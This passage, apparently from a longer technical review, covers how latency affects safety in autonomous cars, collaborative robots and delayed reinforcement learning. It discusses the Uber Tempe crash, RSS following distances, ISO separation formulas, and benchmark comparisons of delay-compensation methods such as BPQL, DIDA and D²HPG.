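A car that plans for 500 ms of latency instead of 100 ms has to drive only a tenth slower. If it plans for 100 ms and the latency turns out to be 500 ms, it hits the obstacle at 36 km/h. A car whose free space is x metres too short reaches the obstacle at √(2ax), where a is its braking deceleration. Because the square root rises steeply from zero, even 10 ms of unplanned delay, which leaves the car 21 cm short, means an impact at 1.6 m/s.

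Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance travelled during the delay grows in proportion to it. Delay therefore makes up a larger share of the stopping distance at low speed. A 500 ms delay accounts for 23% of the stopping distance at 20 m/s and 55% at 5 m/s.

Real brakes also need time to reach full force. The same list of parameters limits jerk, the rate at which the deceleration changes, to 12.65 m/s³, so the car needs 0.47 s to reach 6 m/s². If the deceleration builds up evenly, the stopping distance is almost the same as if the car had waited half that time and then braked at 6 m/s². At 20 m/s this adds 4.7 m.

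### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The system had separate stages for detecting objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's motion, along with a fixed emergency protocol. It was not a reinforcement-learning controller. The delay was part of the emergency protocol and did not come from slow computation.

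According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected the woman 5.6 s before impact. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change erased the record of her earlier movement. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 s before impact. It then began one second of "action suppression", withholding braking while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. By the end of that second, the system could no longer prevent the collision, and its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually.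 The car was travelling at 39 mph (17.4 m/s) just before it hit her.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the suppression affected the car's ability to stop in time. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 m/s. It covered almost 19 m of that distance before the suppression ended. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s². At that rate it needed 20.7 m to stop, so it could have stopped in time only if braking was delayed by less than 0.1 s. But Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate the car needed 26.6 m, so by then the system could not have avoided the collision even without the suppression.

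Braking without the suppression could have reduced the impact speed, but Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ would have restricted the reduction. At that limit, full braking takes 1.4 s to build up, longer than the time that remained, and the car would have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the estimated impact speed falls to about 22 mph.

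The car had lost far more time before the emergency began. When the system first detected the woman, the car was about 107 m away, more than twice the distance it needed to stop. Uber later simulated the crash with new software that kept an object's tracking history and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The simulated car began braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact and did not hit her. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It considered a brief suppression technically defensible in a system still under development, but found that this one, combined with the decision not to use braking to soften an impact, reduced safety.

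### Following another car

Behind a moving car, the response time matters even more than it does in front of a fixed obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which includes a minimum following distance. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate during that time, and then brakes until it stops. The gap must be at least

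d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is the braking rate it will at least achieve, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during the response time. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached. The last is the front car's own braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also keeps moving until it stops.

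*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of these rules, explains that they leave the car's behaviour during the response time open, and that full acceleration is the worst case. Although no sensible driver speeds up towards a braking car, this is a fair assumption for a learned policy with a delay, because the in-flight actions when the front car brakes may well be commands to speed up.

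Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a = 2, b = 6 and B = 7 m/s². With no response time the gap would be 4.8 m, because the two braking distances nearly cancel. At 100 ms it is 7.4 m, and at 500 ms it is 18.4 m. The extra 400 ms lengthens the stopping distance in front of a fixed obstacle by less than a quarter, but makes this gap two and a half times as long. Each 100 ms adds about 2.7 m to the gap instead of 2 m, since the rear car speeds up while responding and must then brake from a higher speed. For two cars driving towards each other, the rule adds a response distance for each of them.

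Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car that keeps to the rule never hits the car in front. The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than B and the rear car never takes longer than ρ to respond, so ρ is a delay bound in control terms. They suggest that regulators should set values like these, because cautious values cover more situations but make the car drive more defensively. If B were unlimited, the car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still.

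### Robots near people

A similar rule applies to industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under the method called speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to slow down or stop before a person comes closer than the protective separation distance:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

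- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers during its reaction time.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

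ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of the specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces the separation formulas to Annex L of the new edition. That annex is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard now has to follow it. The ISO 10218 series covers workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access, not consumer robots in homes.

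Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, write the distance in terms of speeds and times. With a person approaching at v_h, a robot moving at v_r, a reaction time T_r and a braking rate a, the robot needs T_s = v_r/a to stop, and

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The required distance includes the reaction time multiplied by the sum of the person's and the robot's speeds. In one example, the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the robot moves at 1.0 m/s and brakes at 2.0 m/s², the reaction time is 0.2 s, and the last three terms add up to 0.33 m. The required distance is then 1.90 m, of which 0.52 m is due to the reaction time. Another 60 ms of reaction time adds 0.156 m. Worn brakes can add more, for example 0.70 m if the braking rate falls to 1.2 m/s².

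Slowing the robot reduces the required distance only up to a point, because the person walks 0.32 m during the reaction time however slowly the robot moves. At 0.25 m/s, the required distance in this example falls to 0.92 m.

The required distance also depends on what the robot does during the reaction time. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) models a robot that keeps a constant speed until it begins to brake. This is more lenient than the driving rule, which assumes full acceleration. If the robot in the example were accelerating at 5 m/s² when the person appeared, it would reach 2.0 m/s before it started to brake, and the required distance would be about 3.55 m instead of 1.90 m. Assuming constant speed is therefore safe only if something, such as an enforced speed limit, prevents the policy from speeding the robot up. The limit can then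 replace v_r in the formula.

Neural networks that locate people can take up much of a robot's reaction time. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, Bricher and Müller (2025) tested four of these networks on a robot arm. They measured the time from when the robot's controller flashed a light in view of the camera until the robot had slowed to a safe speed. The delay was longest when the light flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because the camera did not capture the flash until the next image. The maximum delays ranged from 305 to 812 ms, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.49 to 1.30 m.

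The slowest network nevertheless gave the shortest average working time in their test. Tightening three screws took 22.8 s, almost the same as with the fastest network. The slowest network located people more precisely, which reduced Z_d and partly made up for the delay. The experiment involved one person and one task, and each delay was the longest measured over five minutes. Bricher and Müller note that safety standards require worst-case times with additional margins.

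A walking robot's stopping time depends on its learned balancing policy and on the phase of its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calculates how far from a humanoid to place a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers a stop when a person breaks it. The standard formula multiplies the person's approach speed by the total stopping time and adds an intrusion distance. The humanoid's part of the stopping process varies and nobody has certified it, so the calculation uses the longest stopping time measured, and the study does not present the result as a certified distance. If the robot is walking towards the curtain, its speed adds to the person's.

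### Averages, probabilities and hard requirements

All of these formulas contain a single response time. If the delay varies, the value to use depends on what the safety requirement demands.

The weakest common requirement limits an average. A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with a cost c(s, a) in addition to the reward, and a budget D for the expected total cost:

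maximise E[Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ D.

Safe reinforcement learning with explicit constraints, which Alves Neto counts among the five main approaches to delay, sets a budget for a safety cost. The cost might be 1 for every step on which a robot is too close to a person. Many training methods enforce the budget with a penalty whose weight rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while it stays below.

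A policy can meet an average safety budget even if one run goes disastrously wrong. Suppose the budget, without discounting, is an average of 5 steps too close per run. A policy that keeps its distance in 99 runs and spends 500 steps too close in the hundredth meets it exactly. Discounting can obscure failures further, because with γ = 0.99 a collision after 1,000 steps adds only 0.00004 to the total.

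A stricter requirement limits the probability of any violation, for example to 1% per run. The average number of violations per run is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 violations per run keeps that probability at or below 1%. If each run has a 1% chance of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 runs is about 63%.

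Yang and colleagues recommend two limits for deciding whether to release a robot. In each critical situation, the probability of an unsafe action must stay below a threshold, with an allowance for the limited number of tests, and the 99th percentile of the loop's delay must stay below a deadline. The second limit is weaker than it sounds, because it allows a robot that makes 50 decisions per second to miss its deadline once every two seconds.

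A hard safety requirement means that some function h of the state, such as the actual distance minus the required distance, must satisfy h(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every time t. Yang and colleagues point out that checking this at intervals does not show that it held in between. A proof can cover every moment, but only under stated assumptions, including a bound on the delay. A larger bound is more likely to hold but leaves fewer states from which safety can be guaranteed.

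### One delay in a million

Suppose a robot makes 50 decisions per second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the delay bound. On average, the robot exceeds the bound once every 1,000,000/50 = 20,000 s, or about every 5.6 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 such robots, this happens every 20 s on average.

Such delays have little effect on whether the robot meets the other two kinds of requirement. Even if every overrun caused a violation, a run of 1,000 decisions would contain 0.001 violations on average, and the probability of any violation would be 0.1%. Both figures are a tenth of what a budget of 0.01 and a limit of 1% allow, but the robot would still break a hard requirement about once per working day.

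Most overruns do no harm, because nothing is in the way or the machine has distance to spare. The acceptable share of harmful overruns depends on the safety target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident at about one per million hours of human driving and propose one per billion hours for automated cars. At 50 decisions per second, if one decision in a million overruns, there are 0.18 overruns per hour. To meet the proposed target, at most one overrun in 180 million could be fatal. It would be unwise to rely on luck to achieve this, especially since the same conditions can increase both delay and danger. A crowded street leaves less free space and can also give the perception software more objects to process.

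Overruns also tend to come in bursts. If they always came ten in a row at the same overall rate, a burst would occur only every 56 hours, but during each one a car at 20 m/s would travel 4 m without a timely command.

Measuring delays for a short time reveals little about events this rare. If one packet in a million arrived later than the bound, independently of the others, a recording of 100,000 packets, the length of Wikman and colleagues' Wi-Fi recording, would contain no late packets nine times out of ten. At 50 decisions per second, an engineer would have to record for nearly 17 hours to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

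## What can a policy learn when the delay is constant and known?

Most research on delayed reinforcement learning assumes that every round trip takes the same number of steps, Δ, and that the designer knows Δ. Under this assumption, rare late packets are no longer a problem. A machine whose delay varies can approximate a constant delay by holding back measurements that arrive early, as the conservative agent of Lee, Kim and colleagues does. When the delay is constant, the policy is always missing the same information, the effect of its last Δ actions.

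### The augmented state

The augmented state at step t consists of the last observed state and the Δ actions chosen since:

x(t) = (s(t − Δ), a(t − Δ), …, a(t − 1)).

At the next step, the observation s(t − Δ + 1) arrives. Its probability depends only on s(t − Δ) and a(t − Δ), and x(t) contains both. The oldest action drops out of the list, and the new action a(t) joins the end. The probability of the next augmented state therefore depends only on the current augmented state and the new action, which is the Markov property.

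The expected reward also depends only on the augmented state x and the action a. The augmented state determines the belief b(s | x), the probability distribution over the present state, and the expected reward is the average of R(s, a) over that belief. Any standard algorithm can therefore learn on augmented states, and a policy with a longer memory could not do better.

This result predates deep learning. *Markov Decision Processes with State-Information Lag* (1972) treated a lag of one step. Altman and Nain (1992), in *Closed-loop control with delayed information*, proved the result for longer lags and applied it to a data network, where a controller sets the rate of new packets from old information about the queue. The best policy switches to the lower rate when the queue length exceeds a threshold that depends on the controller's last action. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov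 decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, covered observation delays, action delays and late costs together. They convert the delayed problem into an undelayed one that differs from the original only in the size of its state space. Late costs do not change which policy is best if the discounting accounts for them. For instance, when every reward comes Δ steps late, all returns shrink by the same factor γ^Δ and the ranking of policies stays the same.

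Leaving the in-flight actions out of a policy's input can prevent it from learning, even at the shortest delay. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), SAC with a constant one-step delay did little better than chance when it received only the observation, but learned the task when it received the augmented state.

### The cost of the extra actions

With |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of Δ steps, there are |S| · |A|^Δ augmented states. For 1,000 states, 5 actions and a delay of 4 steps, that is 1,000 · 5⁴ = 625,000. Two more steps of delay raise the number to 15.6 million. *Variational Delayed Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) quotes a bound on the number of samples that one standard method needs, which grows in proportion to the number of augmented states.

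For a robot with continuous joint angles and motor commands, the input gets longer instead. The simulated runner HalfCheetah has a state of 17 numbers and an action of 6, so a delay of 9 steps lengthens the input from 17 to 71 numbers. A larger network doesn't solve this. In *Belief Projection-Based Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested value networks of four sizes on the augmented state, up to four times their standard width, and found little difference.

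The simplest approach is to leave the in-flight actions out of the policy's input and correct only the credit assignment. dSARSA does this by assigning each reward to the oldest action in flight, the one that has just taken effect, instead of the newest. Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, note that it does very well in practice. However, it cannot solve the cart example, because the best move there depends on the action in flight, which the policy does not see.

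### Predicting the present state

Instead of learning on augmented states, a controller can use the in-flight actions to work out the present state and then act as if there were no delay. In 1957, the engineer O. J. M. Smith proposed a controller of this kind, now known as the Smith predictor. It runs a model of the machine without the delay alongside the real machine and feeds the controller the signal

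ŷ(t) + [y(t) − ŷ(t − T)].

Here ŷ(t) is the model's current output, y(t) is the measurement arriving now, which is already T old, and ŷ(t − T) is the model's output from when that measurement was taken. If the model is exact, the bracket is zero and an engineer can design the controller for the undelayed machine. If the model is wrong or something pushes the machine, the bracket corrects the signal, but only after a delay of T. In its original form, the predictor can't stabilise a machine that is unstable without control, because the model computes each output from its own earlier outputs and any mismatch with the real machine keeps growing.

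Learned versions avoid this by restarting from a real measurement at every step. A network learns to predict the next state from a state and an action. The controller applies the network to s(t − Δ) and the oldest in-flight action, then to the predicted state and the next action, and so on. After Δ predictions, it has an estimate of s(t), and an ordinary policy acts on that estimate. In the example above, this policy handles 1,000 states instead of 625,000.

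The weak point is the chain of predictions. Suppose each prediction is off by at most ε, and the machine's own motion enlarges a difference between two states by at most a factor L per step. The error after k + 1 predictions is then at most L times the error after k, plus ε. Adding this up over the whole delay gives

error ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(Δ − 1)) = ε(L^Δ − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is below 1, earlier errors shrink at each step and their sum levels off, never exceeding 10ε for L = 0.9. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the delay, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against long chains of predictions unless the dynamics are contractive. Prediction is therefore least reliable on unstable machines, which need it most. The balancing machine discussed earlier, which drifts from upright at a rate of 5 per second, has L = e^0.1, or about 1.105, for a control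 step of 20 ms. Its error can reach 12ε after 8 steps and 224ε after 32.

Kim and colleagues' tests on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, fit this pattern. A version of SAC that chains one-step predictions scored 285 at a delay of 3 steps and 282 at 5 steps, slightly more than their own model-free method. At 10 steps, the SAC version scored −72, while their method scored 245.

### Recurrent memory

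A recurrent network keeps an internal memory that it updates at every step from the new observation and its own last action. It can learn which parts of the past to keep, so the designer doesn't have to choose the length of the history. According to Alves Neto, using a recurrent network makes training harder. The algorithm has to store and process whole sequences, the learning signal weakens as it passes back through many steps, and results depend on details such as the memory's initial value. When the delay is constant and known, there seems little reason to accept these difficulties, since the augmented state already lists exactly what the policy has to remember. A recurrent network is more attractive when the delay is unknown.

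### Learning values on undelayed states

SAC trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that follows a state and an action. Only the actor has to work in real time. The critic learns from stored records, and by the time it uses a record, the delayed observation of the true state at the recorded moment has already arrived.

Kim and colleagues built BPQL (belief projection-based Q-learning) on this difference. The actor receives the augmented state, while the critic receives the true state, so on HalfCheetah the critic's state input stays at 17 numbers however long the delay is. The method approximates the value of an augmented state by averaging the values of single states over the belief, and leaves out any part of the value that this average cannot express.

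After a million steps of training on HalfCheetah, SAC with the augmented state scored 6,054 at a delay of 3 steps (150 ms) and 1,297 at 9 steps (450 ms). BPQL scored 8,100 and 5,888. BPQL's advantage is much smaller when the action is a single number, because the augmented state then grows slowly with the delay. On InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole, the two methods scored almost the same at all three delays tested.

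### Imitating an expert that has no delay

Learning from examples usually takes less data than learning by trial and error. Liotet and colleagues use this in DIDA (Delayed Imitation with Dataset Aggregation), which has four steps:

1. Train an expert policy in a simulator without delay.
2. Run the simulator and, at every step, assemble the augmented state that a delayed policy would have had.
3. Record the action that the expert chooses from the true present state.
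4. Train a second network to produce this action from the augmented state, then repeat from step 2 with the second network in control.

The repetition matters because the second network's mistakes lead to situations the expert would never have got into. The expert's actions in those situations show the network how to recover.

With a delay of 5 steps, DIDA came close to its final score on the running and swimming tasks within half a million simulation steps, counting those used to train the expert. On HalfCheetah it beat the other delayed methods but scored far below the expert. Liotet and colleagues suspect this gap arises because each run starts with Δ − 1 random actions, which could leave the robot on its head before the policy takes control.

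Imitation has a more basic flaw when the present state is uncertain. In the cart example with slipping wheels, the cart was at 4 with probability 0.9 and otherwise still at 3. The expert moves left from 4 and right from 3. A network that copies these choices perfectly moves left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, whichever position the cart is in. It goes over the cliff in 0.9 · 0.1 · 0.9, or about 8%, of such situations. A policy trained for the delay would move left. With continuous actions, if an expert swerves left or right around an obstacle depending on its exact position, a network trained to minimise the average squared error may steer straight at the obstacle.

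Liotet and colleagues acknowledge that the copied policy can be suboptimal, and they bound the loss relative to the expert by

2Δ · L_T · L_Q · L_π/(1 − γ).

L_T limits how far the state moves in one step, L_Q limits how sharply the return changes with the action, and L_π limits how sharply the expert's action changes with the state. They conclude that a slightly worse but smoother expert can be better to imitate. The cart's expert is a poor choice by this standard because it reverses direction between two neighbouring positions.

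Variational delayed policy optimization (VDPO), by Wu, Zhan and colleagues, alternates between improving an undelayed policy by reinforcement learning and training a delayed policy to copy it. On most tasks, it achieved scores comparable to the best earlier method's while using about half as many samples. Reinforcement learning takes place only in the small state space, but copying still takes place in the large, augmented one, and the bound on the samples it needs still depends on the number of augmented states.

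Wu, Zhan and colleagues also state that VDPO, DIDA and BPQL all converge to the same average of the expert's actions. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' update rule for BPQL, which favours actions whose average value over the belief is high. In the cart example, that rule would favour left if the penalty for falling were heavy.

### Forecasting without a chain

*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict all Δ missing states in one pass from the last observed state and the actions and rewards since. No prediction is the input to another, so the error bound no longer contains the factor (L^Δ − 1)/(L − 1). It contains the largest error of the direct forecasts instead. The paper does not prove that this error stays small as the delay grows, but in its measurements the error rises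 far more slowly than that of chained predictions.

The table shows scores on three simulated robots, again scaled so that random behaviour is 0 and undelayed SAC is 1. Walker2d is a two-legged robot, and DATS is a method that chains its predictions.

| Task | Delay (steps) | DATS | BPQL | Direct forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
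| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Hopper | 8 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Hopper | 32 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hopper | 128 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Walker2d | 8 | 0.13 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| Walker2d | 32 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Direct forecasting beats chained prediction in every setting, but BPQL beats both at a delay of 8 steps on all three robots and at 32 steps on Hopper. The forecasting methods also had an advantage in this comparison, because they learned from a public collection of recorded runs that BPQL did not use.

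The longest delay, 128 steps, is extreme. It lasts about 1 s on Hopper and Walker2d and 6.4 s on HalfCheetah, at the step lengths Kim and colleagues list. The rows for 8 and 32 steps are more relevant to robots with delays of 100 or 200 ms.

Forecasting also takes time, which adds to the delay it is meant to compensate for. The transformer needed about 4.2 ms at every delay. DATS needed 1.1 ms for 8 steps, 3.9 ms for 32 and 15 ms for 128, so the transformer is faster only at long delays.

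### Merging equivalent augmented states

Many augmented states describe the same situation. If the cart was at 2 with a move to the right in flight, or at 4 with a move to the left in flight, it is now at 3, and the best action is the same. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) merges augmented states that lead to the same belief. If the machine is deterministic, every augmented state corresponds to one present state, so the 625,000 augmented states merge into at most 1,000. Lee, Kim and Han prove that merging then does not reduce performance, and that the bound on the number of samples no longer depends on the delay.

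When the dynamics are random, two augmented states seldom give exactly the same belief. Merging states with similar beliefs loses some performance, and the paper bounds this loss in terms of the differences in reward and transition probabilities within each merged group.

Learning which states are equivalent is hard when the inputs are continuous, so the practical version, D²HPG, treats the undelayed problem as the one with equivalent states merged. This is exact only for a deterministic machine. D²HPG reconstructs undelayed records from the delayed ones, trains an undelayed actor and critic on them, and pulls the delayed policy towards the undelayed actor. BPQL trains the delayed policy at the same time.

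Lee, Kim and Han tested the method at delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The table gives the returns with the 20-step delay, averaged over a million training steps and five runs. Ant is a four-legged robot.

| Task | SAC, no delay | Chained prediction | SAC, augmented state | VDPO | BPQL | D²HPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,279 | 818 | 697 | 2,420 | 2,070 | 2,694 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,608 | 553 | 111 | 2,342 | 2,861 | 4,089 |
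| Hopper | 2,435 | 596 | 299 | 1,360 | 1,527 | 1,819 |
| Walker2d | 3,306 | 103 | 347 | 795 | 847 | 1,152 |
| Humanoid | 3,228 | 407 | 341 | 791 | 1,198 | 1,830 |
| InvertedPendulum | 964 | 68 | 341 | 19 | 568 | 637 |

D²HPG leads on every task at this delay. At 5 steps, the methods are closer together. D²HPG and BPQL are nearly equal on HalfCheetah, with 5,226 and 5,216, and VDPO leads on Ant and Walker2d. Because the returns are averaged over training, they depend on how fast a method learns as well as how good its final policy is. That may be why VDPO, BPQL and D²HPG all score higher than undelayed SAC on Ant at 5 steps.

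Unlike BPQL, D²HPG assumes that the machine is deterministic, which can be tested by adding noise to the motor commands. With a delay of 10 steps and random errors of 10% of the maximum command, D²HPG kept 65% of its noise-free return on HalfCheetah and 78% on Ant, while BPQL kept 75% and 69%. Neither method is clearly more robust to the noise.

### Which methods need an undelayed simulator

When the delay is a known number of steps, Δ, the state at step t arrives at step t + Δ, and a computer can then pair it with the action that took effect at step t. BPQL and D²HPG need only these realigned records, so they could in principle learn on a physical robot. The same records are enough to train a one-step prediction model.

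DIDA and VDPO also need an expert that has trained without delay. A programmer can switch the delay off in a simulator but not on a robot, so this requirement is easy to meet when training takes place in simulation, although the simulator will still differ from the robot in the usual ways. Liotet and colleagues suggest training the expert on realigned records instead, but leave this for later work.

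Direct forecasting falls in between, because its policy learns in the delayed environment but its forecaster first learns from recordings made without delay. On Hopper with a delay of 32 steps, the method scored 0.68 with a forecaster trained only on those recordings, 0.84 when the forecaster also kept learning during the policy's training, and 0.10 when the forecaster was trained from scratch alongside the policy. Realigned recordings from the delayed machine could replace the ones made without delay, but they would contain only the situations that a delayed controller gets into.

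### Average reward and safety

These studies rank methods by average reward and seldom count safety violations. A return of 4,089 on HalfCheetah, for example, mostly reflects how fast the robot ran. A forecast with a small average error may still be badly wrong when a mistake would be dangerous, so a safety filter that relies on prediction needs a bound on the error. Alves Neto lists stability certification and standard benchmarks among the field's open problems.

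InvertedPendulum is an exception because failures can be read directly from its score. The policy earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up, and a run ends after 1,000 steps or when the pole falls. In Kim and colleagues' tests with a delay of 9 steps, SAC with the augmented state scored 1,000.0 with a standard deviation of zero over five training runs, so the pole never fell. BPQL scored 985.6 with a standard deviation of 28.6. Its average reward was nearly equal to SAC's, but it did not meet a hard requirement that the pole never fall.

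## What changes when the delay is random and cannot be observed?

When the delay is random and unobserved, the controller still has a record of every action it sent, but it cannot determine which ones the machine has carried out or when the action it is now choosing will take effect.

### Sent, but perhaps not carried out

Suppose the cart repeats its last move whenever no new command arrives in time, and the cliff is at position 5 on its line. The last observation showed the cart at 3, moving right, and the policy has since sent one command, "left". If that command arrived in time, the cart is now at 2 and should move right. If it was late, the cart repeated its move to the right, is now at 4, and must move left. The last observation and the list of sent actions are the same in both cases, so the augmented state no longer has the Markov property.

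Packets can also overtake one another. Suppose one packet leaves at step 1 and takes 4 steps, and the next leaves at step 2 and takes 2 steps. The newer packet arrives at step 4 and the older one at step 5. The machine should ignore the older packet because it is based on older information. Wikman and colleagues point out that the agent then never learns the older packet's delay. They describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state includes the packets in transit and their arrival times.

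*CALF* lists several standard remedies that engineers use when controlling machines over networks, including repeating the last command when a packet fails to arrive, and using timestamps and sequence numbers to detect old or misordered packets. These keep the machine running and protect it from stale commands, but they don't tell the policy what state the system will be in when its next action takes effect. Another common workaround is to wait for the missing observation. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, object that a car whose fastest sensor detects a sudden obstacle cannot wait for its slower sensors, and that braking by default may not be safe either.

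### Holding everything to the worst case

The simplest response is to make the delay constant by padding it to the maximum. The conservative agent of Lee and colleagues does this by waiting to use each observation until it is as old as the maximum delay. Suppose the maximum delay is 3 steps and the states from steps 1, 2 and 3 arrive at steps 3, 5 and 4. The agent uses them in their original order at steps 4, 5 and 6, when each is exactly 3 steps old. Any method for constant delays then works without modification. Lee and colleagues also suggest padding for D²HPG, their method of merging equivalent augmented states, because it assumes a fixed delay.

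Holding back observations cannot even out delays that arise after the decision, such as those on the miniature car's command link, which were the car's longest. An action buffer on the machine solves this problem. Each action is sent with the step at which it is due, counted from the timestamp of the observation it was based on, and waits in the buffer until then. This keeps the total delay constant wherever in the round trip the variation arises, provided that no round trip exceeds the assumed maximum.

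Lee and colleagues tested the conservative agent with BPQL on six simulated tasks, with delays spread evenly between 1 step and a maximum of 5, 10 or 20. On HalfCheetah with a maximum of 20, it scored 3,727, while ordinary BPQL with a constant delay of 20 steps scored 3,063. The two problems are equivalent in theory, so the gap roughly indicates how much results vary between sets of five training runs.

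In the paper's results table, a version of SAC that chains one-step predictions outscored the conservative agent by 934 to 567 on InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, with delays of up to 20 steps. The paper nevertheless presents the conservative agent as the strongest method on all tasks.

Evenly spread delays also make padding seem to add little delay. If delays are spread evenly from 1 to 20 steps, the average is 10.5, so padding every delay to 20 steps less than doubles it. On the library Wi-Fi that Wikman and colleagues recorded, padding to the 99th percentile of 16 steps makes the average delay almost six times as long, and padding to the recorded maximum makes it 17 times as long.

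### Training on many delays

An engineer can also train the policy under many different delays instead of removing the variation. This is a form of domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies properties that may differ on the real machine. Its weakness is that the policy cannot observe the delay, so the same observation and action lead to different results, and the policy has to find one compromise for all delays.

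In *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays* (2020), Sandha, Garcia and colleagues proposed Time-in-State, a method that gives the policy the measured timing as an extra input. They trained driving policies for a 1/18-scale car in a simulator, with computing delays between 10 and 120 ms. Half of the policies received only camera images, while the others also received the computing delay and the interval between images. The team then ran three policies of each type on a real track, making 24 attempts per type at each delay.

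| Computing delay (ms) | Laps completed with timing input (of 24) | Laps completed without it (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 17 | 11 |
| 100 | 13 | 7 |

Either gap alone could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain two gaps of the same size. Speed partly explains the gaps. In simulation, the policies with timing input slowed from 1.50 to 1.40 m/s as the delay rose from 20 to 100 ms, while the others stayed at about 1.45 m/s. Even with the timing input, the car failed to complete 11 of 24 laps at 100 ms.

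Time-in-State works if the last measured delay predicts the next one well. That was true in the car's training, where the delay was fixed for each run apart from about 5 ms of jitter. The method therefore suits a policy that must run on computers of different speeds, but it offers less protection against a network delay that jumps from one command to the next.

### Correcting past experience

The agent cannot observe an action's delay in advance, but it can often calculate the delay later. If each observation carries the timestamp of the last action applied before it, the agent can match that action to its own records and find the delay. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* introduces Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC), an algorithm that uses these measured delays to assign credit correctly.

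Like SAC, DCAC learns from stored records, many of which come from older versions of the policy. If a record has a total delay of five steps, the states and rewards observed over the next five steps result entirely from actions sent before the record begins. DCAC can therefore replace the actions sent during those steps with the ones the current policy would choose, and the recorded states and rewards remain valid. This gives it five steps of real rewards that fit the current policy, so it has to estimate only the return after those steps.

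In theory, this multiplies the estimate's error by γ⁵. For γ = 0.99, that leaves 95% of the error, compared with 99% for a one-step update. DCAC's advantage in the paper's tests was larger than one might expect from these figures. Under Wi-Fi delays recorded between a computer and a flying robot, it clearly beat SAC with the same inputs, although all the algorithms failed on the Ant task.

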